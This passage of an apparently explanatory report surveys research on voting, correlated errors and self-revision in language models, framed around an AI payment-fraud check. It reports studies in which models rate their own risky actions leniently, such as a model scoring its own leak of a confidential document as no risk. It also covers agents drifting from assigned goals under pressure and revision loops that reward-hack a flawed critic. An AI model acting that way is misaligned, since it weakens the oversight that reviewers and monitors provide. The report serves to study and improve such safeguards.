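These models are fairly small, and the questions mostly test background knowledge. Voting helps much more on school mathematics, probably because more of the errors there are random slips. Self-consistency raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on such problems by almost 18 points.

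When samples share an error, their agreement is misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied 265,000 samples, 50 per case, from questions in GPQA and a mathematics competition. In one part of the study, samples agreed strongly on 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those were wrong. An exploratory check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 found the same overconfidence, and models from other companies made some of the same confident errors.

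### Different models, same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random.

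Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did models with the same architecture. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company was associated with an increase of 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture with an increase of 7.6. But models from different companies can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

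This measure matters because wrong votes do more damage when they agree. If the only choice is to approve or block a payment, two models that are both wrong must agree.

Forecasting errors appear to correlate even more strongly, though the way they are measured can inflate the figure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three act like one forecaster with some noise. Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Subtracting the same outcome from every forecast makes the errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. For example, if two forecasters always say about 50%, with independent random variation of 10 percentage points, their errors would correlate at about 0.96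 on questions where both outcomes are equally common.

On average, the three models overestimated the probability of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points respectively, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. Averaging their forecasts leaves a bias of about 11 points.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026). A vote of all 15 answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the vote did not help because the models fail together.

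Shared errors certainly made the vote much less accurate. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time. The vote still beat the average model by nearly ten points. It also gave the weakest model, which was 57.7% accurate, the same weight as Gemini, so differences in model quality may explain some of the gap between the vote and the best model.

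Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and they say the group collectively "knows" the answer. But each question had four options, so at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore no evidence of hidden knowledge that a better voting rule could recover.

### When every model is wrong

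Open-ended questions give a better test because a random guess is unlikely to be right. In June 2026 Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH-500. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model was wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that all of them attempted, or 5.2%. If β is the share of tasks on which every model fails, then no procedure that selects one of the models' answers can have an accuracy above

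1 − β

The ceiling for these problems is 94.8%. It applies to any vote and any system that chooses which model to trust, but not to a procedure that can write a new answer or use an external check.

How often every model fails on the same question depends heavily on how the question is put. Chen asked 79 GPQA questions first with multiple-choice options and then without. With options, the models never all got the same question wrong. Without them, every model failed on 10 of the 79 (12.7%). The models knew just as much science, but they could no longer reach the right answer by guessing or elimination. Models that look safe as a panel when choosing between "approve" and "reject" may still all miss the same problem when they have to say what is wrong with a supplier's email.

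Correlations between pairs of AI models do not determine how often a large group fails together. Chen used the measured correlations in standard statistical models, which predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on 2.1–2.3% of the mathematics problems, but the real rate was more than twice as high. Anchan and Sen similarly showed that pairwise correlations do not determine the shared-failure floor of a vote.

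The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 may also reflect errors in the answer key or the automatic grading, since a wrong key makes every correct model look wrong. In their own data, Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of questions for possible errors in the key. Chen found a similar pattern on programming problems graded by running the code, where all 18 models tested failed the same 5 of 63 problems.

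### Do better models share more mistakes?

In February 2025 Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. More accurate models agree more often simply because they are right more often, so the researchers corrected for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

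Here "chance" means the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. The researchers divided the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more wrong answers, after accounting for company and architecture.

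In the code study by Nogueira and colleagues, by contrast, stronger models had more distinctive failures, while the failures of weak models such as Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2 overlapped most. The researchers suggest that strong models avoid the simple errors that weak ones share. On one problem, four models produced 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time, and the strongest models produced none.

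The type of task may explain the disagreement. On multiple-choice questions, a weak model often guesses, which scatters its errors across the options. A stronger model guesses less, so more of its remaining errors may be plausible wrong answers that other strong models also choose. In programming, weak models may all use the same obvious but inadequate method. None of these studies tests the trend on agents that investigate a case with tools, so it could run in either direction for them.

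Even if errors do become more alike, better models can still fail together less often. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relation for two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ and error correlation ρ:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

As models improve, a second checker can become less useful even while the pair becomes more reliable. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of frauds and their errors correlate at 0.3. Together they miss 8.8% of frauds, and the second catches 56% of the frauds that the first misses. If better versions each miss 5% but their errors correlate at 0.6, together they miss only 3.1%, but the second catches only 38% of the frauds that the first misses.

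### What mixing models buys, and what it costs

Chen directly compared resampling one model with mixing several. Samples from the best single model had an error correlation of 0.80, while six different models of roughly similar accuracy (74% to 86.5%) had a correlation of 0.42. With three votes each, the mixed group was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate, and it was more accurate in all 60 ways of dividing the samples. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

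But when Chen ignored model quality, weaker models outvoted stronger ones. Across all 455 possible groups of three from a set of 15 models, an equal vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard multiple-choice test, and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix of questions.

A small calculation shows why. It takes a strong model with a 5% error rate and uses the common-shock model for correlated errors:

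| Who votes | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| The strong model alone | 5.0% |
| Three samples of the strong model, correlation 0.8 | 4.1% |
| Three equally strong models, correlation 0.4 | 2.4% |
| The strong model and two with 20% error rates, fully independent | 5.6% |

The last group has perfect diversity but is worse than the strong model alone. In 3.8% of cases, the strong model is right but the two weaker models outvote it.

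Other experiments fit this pattern. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with groups made from each model's own samples. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures they tested was significantly better than the best single-model group. In the code study, the most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, but one of them, GPT-OSS, scored 0.98 alone. A company should measure how well its best single model performs before it pays for a mixed panel.

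How much harm a weak checker does depends on the aggregation rule. Under an any-alarm rule, where one objection stops an action, a weak checker cannot outvote a strong one that objects. Adding it can only reduce the number of bad actions that get through, though it also causes more false alarms. Gorbett and colleagues studied pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, that judged whether claims were true. The less accurate model in a pair rejected about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate one accepted. That would be a substantial gain for a payment check, though the other 60% would still pass both models.

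Choosing models from different families is a poor way to find a good pair. Gorbett and colleagues mostly used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest depends on how accurate the two models are. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, which is far more than the difference between same-family and different-family pairs.

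A promising alternative is to select models by how differently they write. Tieman and Markou (September 2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of answers compressed together. Two texts with similar structure compress into a smaller file than two with different structure. They corrected for length and character mix by repeating the measurement on scrambled versions of the answers.

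Pairs of models whose answers compressed less well together tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, although the association was modest. Under a majority vote, groups of five models chosen by this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than groups of equal capability, and slightly more correct ones. Some of the benefit came from abstention, because a group gave no answer unless three members agreed. Choosing the group requires no answer key, so the method is practical for a company with few labelled cases. But the benchmarks had fixed answers, and Tieman and Markou leave testing the method on agents with tools to future work.

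### Finding shared mistakes without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors in cases where nobody knows the right answer. They gave two models a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept both claims, they are wrong about the same one, so counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error.

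The minimum can be far below the true rate. The researchers tested the models on three sets of claims, adjusting the text answers to remove a tendency to say "yes". Of the statements that both models accepted, 8% to 37% were false, depending on the set, but the contradiction check could prove only 2% to 11% false. The check misses any case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A skilful forgery would produce this kind of error, because two agents that believe the email is genuine will accept "the supplier asked for this change" and reject "the supplier did not ask for this change".

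They then trained a detector on the models' internal activations to rank the claims that both models had accepted. With labelled examples from the same dataset, it ranked a shared error as more suspicious than a correct agreement 82% of the time, where chance is 50%. On unfamiliar datasets this fell to about 65%. Using both models' activations worked no better than using the better model's alone. A probe trained only to tell true claims from false ones reached 90% on familiar data, so a more accurate checker found more of the shared errors than a closer comparison of the two models.

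## Can a model find and repair its own mistakes?

Unlike a vote, revision can produce an answer that none of the samples reached, but in a single round the model must detect that something is wrong, locate the error, repair it, and leave the correct parts alone. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detection, location and repair as separately measurable abilities. For a safeguard, leaving correct work alone matters just as much, because most of a good agent's drafts contain no errors.

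Suppose the draft in the bank case recommends approval and states that the supplier confirmed by phone, although nobody made the call. The critic may find no errors. It may object to the invoice number, which is correct, and miss the false claim about the phone call. It may identify the false sentence but only soften it to "the supplier appears to have confirmed". Or it may fix that sentence but, while rewriting the report, delete the accurate observation that the sender's address is one letter off.

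The chance of repairing a wrong draft is the product of the success rates of the first three steps. If a critic detects 60% of wrong drafts, locates the error in 70% of those and repairs 80% of the errors it locates, it repairs 34% of wrong drafts. Perfect repair would raise this only to 42%, while perfect detection would raise it to 56%.

### Two rates decide whether a round helps

Let a be the probability that a round repairs a wrong answer, and b the probability that it spoils a right one. If accuracy before the round is p, accuracy afterwards is

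p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If both rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy tends to

a/(a + b)

which is the level at which repairs and spoiled answers balance. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05 the limit is 80%. A system that starts at 60% improves to 65% after one round, but a system that starts at 85% falls to 83.75%. The same reviser helps the weaker system and harms the stronger one.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) defined the two rates, calling a the "Critique Score" and 1 − b the "Confidence Level". *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extended them to repeated rounds. Liu and Meng's *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* uses the model to derive a rule that an answer should be revised only if a/b is greater than p/(1 − p).

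This threshold rises steeply with accuracy. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that a must be more than 3 times b at 75% accuracy and more than 19 times b at 95%. At 95% accuracy, a round that spoils more than about 5.3% of right answers does net harm even if it repairs every error. This is a problem for a safeguard, because companies mostly give consequential tasks to agents that are already right most of the time.

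How often a reviser corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solutions. With solutions from Mistral, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In a separate experiment on 357 programs that already passed their tests, adding material from a second model to the reviser's context raised the number of spoiled programs from 28 to 100, even though the reviser's instruction stayed the same.

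### Revision without outside help

The best-known early result was negative. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to 200 grade-school math problems, and the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. These totals don't show how many mistakes GPT-4 repaired. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so it could have repaired none and spoiled eight correct ones, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17.

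Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4 revised only the answers that the answer key marked wrong. The number of right answers rose to 195. The model never revised a right answer, so b was zero and the gain came from repairing four of the nine wrong ones. A 2024 survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that no earlier work had shown prompted models correcting themselves using their own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. It found that self-correction did work with reliable external feedback or large-scale fine-tuning.

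Newer models do better, at least where answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models in June 2026 with no tools or outside feedback. One task, SAT, asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values can be very hard to find but are simple to check. The other tasks in the table are multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The rates follow from the shares of answers that Stav and colleagues report as changing in each direction:

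| Model and task | a | b | Accuracy before and after | Limit a/(a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 74% | 0% | 75.6% → 93.6% | 100% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 50% | 6% | 34.6% → 65.0% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH | 25% | 3% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 20% | 38% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 77% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 14% |

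When a task is easy to check, a model repairs more of its wrong answers and spoils fewer of its right ones, because it can better tell which are which. The same Claude model spoiled none of its right answers on SAT but 38% of them on BBEH. On Humanity's Last Exam it lost 77% of its right answers and still scored slightly higher after revision, though the difference was not statistically significant. Most of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, which revision replaced with other guesses. These results compare revision with a single answer, not with a vote that uses as much compute as the revision.

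Revision can also degrade work that has no single right answer. In Codenames, a word game in which players give one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. A model that almost always changes its draft is probably not checking whether the draft needs changing, so a company can use the rate of changes as a simple warning sign.

For open-ended work, the main obstacle seems to be finding the mistake. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities, with GPT-4.1 grading each answer against a checklist of about ten items. Over five turns without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 1.8 percentage points to 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. When told which checklist items it had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 79.7 points to 98.4%.

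That contrast somewhat overstates the models' skill at repair, because the guided models were in effect reading the marking scheme, which often reveals what the answer should contain. The contrast still suggests that a better source of criticism would have helped much more than a better reviser.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, already correct some errors along the way, so they have less to gain from a separate round of correction. In *RefineBench*, the scores of commercial reasoning models changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points over five turns without guidance. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* proposes that stronger models also make "deeper" errors that are harder to fix. If so, p rises and a falls as models improve, and both changes make an unaided round less worthwhile.

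### Errors in the model's own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge, or because it doesn't apply what it knows to its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these two causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

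Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that were not reasoning models, meaning they made almost two thirds fewer successful corrections when the error was in their own text than when it came from the user. Claude Sonnet 4, a newer commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. On the trivial questions, it reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error came from the user and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own reply.

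Reasoning models had almost no blind spot. Tsui traces the difference to training data. The typical training example for ordinary chat models contains no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training, so the models already had much of the ability to correct themselves.

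The 64.5% figure does not estimate how many errors a deployed agent misses, because Tsui planted the errors and never asked the models to review their text. A critique-and-revise loop explicitly asks for criticism. Tsui also took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as someone else's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, and may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest.

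A related bias persists in reasoning models and when models are explicitly asked to review their work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rate the quality or risk of actions. Each model rated the same action once in the conversation that produced it and once in a new conversation, where it appeared in the user's message. In a new conversation, the models rated working code above faulty code about 99% of the time. When they rated code in the reply that produced it, this fell to 89%, mainly because they rated faulty code higher.

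In some extreme cases, Claude Opus 4 rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 in the conversation where it had leaked the document. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model that it had written the code did not cause the bias, so the position of the text in the conversation seems to matter more than a label saying who wrote it.

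Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was strongest when models rated actions they had just generated, and weak or absent when they rated actions by people or other models. A company that tests its reviewer model on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well the model will review its own work.

### Moving the review to a fresh session

An obvious remedy is to show the finished draft to the same model in a new session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors found:

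| Who reviews the draft | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session that sees only the draft | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session that also sees the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review after the first | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that the fresh session beat every alternative. Song later withdrew part of that claim. The wider advantage came from the first of three runs, and Song excluded one run of same-session reviews because its records might not be real model output. The remaining finding is that a fresh session does better than a second review in the same session. Its lead over a single same-session review is not statistically significant. A language difference also complicates the remaining finding, since the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English.

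The two studies' results probably differ because they measured different things. Khullar and colleagues measured how leniently a model rates a whole action, while Song measured whether it finds particular faults. A less lenient reviewer still has to find the faults, and the fresh sessions missed 73% of the planted errors. Because Song planted the errors, the model had also not made them itself, and the bias is weakest for text that a model did not generate.

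By Song's estimate, a fresh session reads only about 5,000 tokens, instead of 50,000 or more. It is a sensible default for a reviewer that approves or blocks an action, where leniency is the main danger. But it may raise b as well as a, because about two thirds of the problems fresh sessions reported did not match a planted error. The reviewer also needs the evidence. In the bank case, a session given only the report cannot detect that the phone call never happened, so the company should also give it the original email and the call log.

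### Acting on correct criticism

Finding a mistake does not guarantee that a model can repair it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tested repair separately from detecting and locating mistakes. It asked 19 models to write texts that met exact rules, such as a set number of words or a required word in a given position. After each draft, a program listed every rule the text still broke, and the model had up to eight revisions to satisfy them all.

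Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 92.8%, but several recent models succeeded far less often, including DeepSeek V4 Flash (74.0%) and Qwen3.7 Plus (69.0%). The strongest models can therefore act on complete and correct feedback almost every time, at least for simple rules about wording and length.

Larger models were not reliably better at revising. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, averaged 75.8%, while the much larger Qwen3 32B averaged 56.0%. When Jiang and colleagues gave Llama and three other small models the same first drafts on the word-count tasks, Llama succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than the others. One Qwen3 model typically left the word count unchanged when told to cut up to ten words or add up to 20. When revision failed, the model had usually repeated an earlier draft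 exactly, and deleting the earlier conversation did not reliably fix this.

Somewhat older models show the same weakness on harder problems. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models kept wrong answers despite targeted criticism from a critic that had seen the right answer. The researchers ruled out the models' confidence and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations, but did not find the cause. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models also made limited use of a teacher's feedback over several turns, though the larger models used it better. A company that wants a cheap model to revise work should test it on revision, since general benchmarks may not predict how well it revises.

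### Tests, tools and trained critics

An external check can improve both rates without changing the reviser. Suppose that, of the answers a critic flags, a reviser repairs 40% of the wrong ones and spoils 25% of the right ones. If the critic is the model itself and flags 50% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, then a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, and accuracy tends to 80% as before. If the critic is instead a test that flags 90% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones, then a = 0.36 and b = 0.0025, and the limit rises to 99.3%.

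That limit is optimistic because the formula gives every remaining error the same chance of repair in each round, but a test usually misses the same kinds of error every time. If the system starts at 85% accuracy and the test always misses the same tenth of the errors, at least 1.5% of answers will stay wrong however often the loop runs. In the bank case, a call to the number on file would expose a forged email, but not a fraud by someone in the supplier's accounts department.

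The loop should also stop when the check passes, because further revision risks making the answer worse for no gain. The answer key helped GPT-4 in this way in 2023 by stopping it from revising the 191 answers it already had right.

A check can also run before the model finishes its draft. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a program reads a model's reasoning as it appears and tests each mathematical claim. When a claim fails, the program stops the model, discards everything after the faulty step and adds a sentence that begins with "Wait" and states the two values that do not match. The model then continues, and the program interrupts it at most three times per question. The program detects and locates errors for the model and keeps later steps from building on them, but this method only works for claims that a program can verify.

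Many agent tasks have no such test, so the next option is a trained critic. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic for criticism that led to better drafts. The critic wrote four criticisms of each draft, another model wrote five revisions in response to each criticism, and a judge compared every revision with the original draft. The more revisions the judge preferred, the higher the reward for that criticism.

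With Llama 3 8B as the critic, this training raised the average preference for revised answers, as judged by GPT-4, from 75.8% to 84.3%. When models revised their own answers without a critic, the figure was 72.6%. Training the same critic to write criticisms that a judge liked, without considering the revisions, lowered the figure to 72.9%, so criticism that appeals to a judge is evidently not always useful for revision. The models are old, though, and a preference score does not separate the mistakes a revision fixes from those it introduces.

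The reviser can also learn to correct itself through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many lines of reasoning and is rewarded for right answers. The reward can encourage the model to abandon a bad approach. DeepSeek-R1 learned this way, and two Llama models trained on its reasoning had blind spots 84% smaller on average than their base versions in *Self-Correction Bench*. This training mostly improves the first answer, which helps safety but leaves fewer easy errors for a later round to fix.

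### Measuring the rates before deployment

A company can estimate a and b by recording whether each test case was right before and after revision. A good agent makes few errors, however, so the estimate of a is imprecise. Suppose an agent is right on 190 of 200 test cases, and revision repairs four of the ten wrong ones. The 95% confidence interval for a runs from about 12% to 74%. If b is 2%, revision improves accuracy only when a is above 38%, which falls inside that interval, so the company cannot tell from this test whether to use revision. Adding test cases that the agent is known to get wrong would give a better estimate of a.

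Rates from ordinary cases may also not apply to unusual ones. Reitich found that pooled estimates could mispredict the result when the mix of easy and hard problems changed, and that separate estimates for each group were more accurate on average. For supplier emails, a company should measure the rates for convincing forgeries separately.

Liu and Meng's rule also counts every mistake equally. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests, ten of them fraudulent, and its only errors are approving three of the frauds. A review then stops two of those three but wrongly refers 20 honest requests to a person. Accuracy falls from 99.7% to 97.9%, so the round fails the rule by a wide margin. Yet it prevented two fraudulent payments and added only 20 phone calls, a trade most companies would accept. A different review could raise accuracy by clearing honest requests while also causing the agent to drop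 a correct fraud alarm. The company therefore needs separate values of a and b for harmful approvals and for needless referrals.

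## What changes over many rounds of revision?

The limit a/(a + b) applies when a reviser repairs and spoils answers at constant rates. Those rates can change over many rounds because the reviser reads text produced in earlier rounds. This can cause drift, a gradual movement away from the original goal, specification or standard.

Drift has at least three causes. A model can copy errors from earlier work in its context. In the bank case, the false statement that the supplier confirmed by phone might survive from draft to draft. A model can also revise a text to score higher with a critic whose scores are partly wrong, which might make the report more persuasive without making it more accurate. Finally, a model can drop requirements that nobody wrote down. If asked to shorten the report, it might cut the reminder that company policy requires a call.

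### Copying earlier errors

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested whether a wrong draft makes the next attempt worse. They chose problems that good open-weight models sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong. Eleven models attempted these problems with no draft, and then again after reading one or two wrong drafts, with an instruction to check each draft before answering. These are some of the results with one wrong draft:

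| Model and test | Right with no draft | Right after a wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 51.9% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, arithmetic puzzles (Game of 24) | 78.5% | 43.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science questions (GPQA) | 58.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5, competition mathematics (HMMT 2025) | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, competition mathematics (HMMT 2025) | 99.4% | 99.4% |

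The strongest models lost little accuracy when revising a wrong draft, but GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, lost a lot. It corrected a wrong draft 17.5% of the time, and would have been nearly three times as likely to succeed if it had discarded the draft and started again. These AIME figures come from only ten problems, but the model lost about as much on 653 arithmetic puzzles and 569 general-knowledge questions.

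In an ordinary loop the first draft is often right, so the researchers also let GPT-OSS-20B revise its own drafts, whether right or wrong, in 16 separate chains. Its average accuracy fell over the rounds, while a majority vote among independent samples became steadily more accurate. This is direct evidence for sampling over refinement, but it comes from one of the models most affected by wrong drafts.

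In the arithmetic puzzles, a player must combine four numbers to make 24. Each answer is a small tree of operations, so the researchers could count how many edits turn one tree into another. The models' answers were closer to a wrong draft when they had read it than when they hadn't. The models were reusing parts of the draft's approach rather than repeating it word for word.

Accuracy still fell substantially on most tests when the prompt told the model that the draft was wrong and warned against copying it. Cheng and colleagues also separately examined the runs in which the model itself had correctly rejected the draft. In those runs, Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than with no draft. This weakness differs from the self-correction blind spot, in which a model fails to correct an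 error in its own text, because here the model has identified the draft as wrong and still follows it.

An agent can also copy a goal from earlier behaviour. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed it towards the other goal, without ordering it to change. When the instructions simply stated the goal, all four models drifted. On a scale from 0 to 1, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell a great deal when the instructions told the agent to ignore the other goal completely.

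Drift was harder to prevent when the agent had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to its main one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost perfectly even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the phase but replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of these meaningless replies in the context. The drift therefore seems to come more from imitating past behaviour than from the length of the context. However, most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

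*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models. All of them kept to the profit goal almost perfectly under 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered, but only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across all the trading tests.

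However, the new agents inherited GPT-4o mini's portfolio as well as text, and the drift score measured how much money was in the wrong stocks. In a version with a temporary goal, agents typically invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old holdings. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when explicitly told that the whole budget, including current holdings, had to serve the goal. Some of the measured drift may therefore reflect uncertainty about what to do with an inherited position. Similarly, if an earlier agent has saved a fraudster's bank details, its replacement has to undo that change as well as handle the next email correctly.

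The effect was also much weaker in a second setting, a simulated emergency room. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. (The assigned goal there was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, so "drift" meant treating the sickest first. A low drift score measures obedience to the assigned goal, so it indicates safe behavior only if that goal is safe.) Menon and colleagues suspect that models find it harder to recover in the trading task because it offers more tools and possible actions.

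### Rewriting for a flawed critic

When a critic scores each draft, a revision loop can favour changes that raise the score over changes that improve the work. For example, if the critic mistakes detail for evidence, the reviser can raise the score by describing a supplier's invoices at greater length, even though nobody has phoned the supplier. Researchers call this reward hacking. Best-of-N has a related problem because it selects answers whose quality the scorer overestimates, but a revision loop can also produce new text that exploits the scorer's mistakes.

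The main experiment is fairly old. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 college application essays by human writers. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 served as both the judge, scoring an essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and the author, rewriting it. After five rewrites, human annotators scored every version using the same criteria, and no annotator saw more than one version of the same essay.

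With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. When the same model judged each essay in a new conversation, without the earlier drafts, it gave scores close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 could therefore judge the essays better than it had, and the shared history seems to have inflated its scores.

The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds the judge and the author could see. When the judge and author saw the same number of rounds, even just one, a gap appeared between the judge's scores and human scores. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, although with so few essays the study could have missed a real one. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge and an author with the same context misread the criteria in the same way. Judge and human scores kept rising together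 only for grammar and punctuation, which leave less room for interpretation.

GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and human scores for its later essays rose. More recent evidence is indirect. Khullar and colleagues found that newer models are lenient towards their own recent actions. A revision loop could exploit this bias, but their experiment did not measure whether repeated revision makes it worse.

### Losing requirements that nobody wrote down

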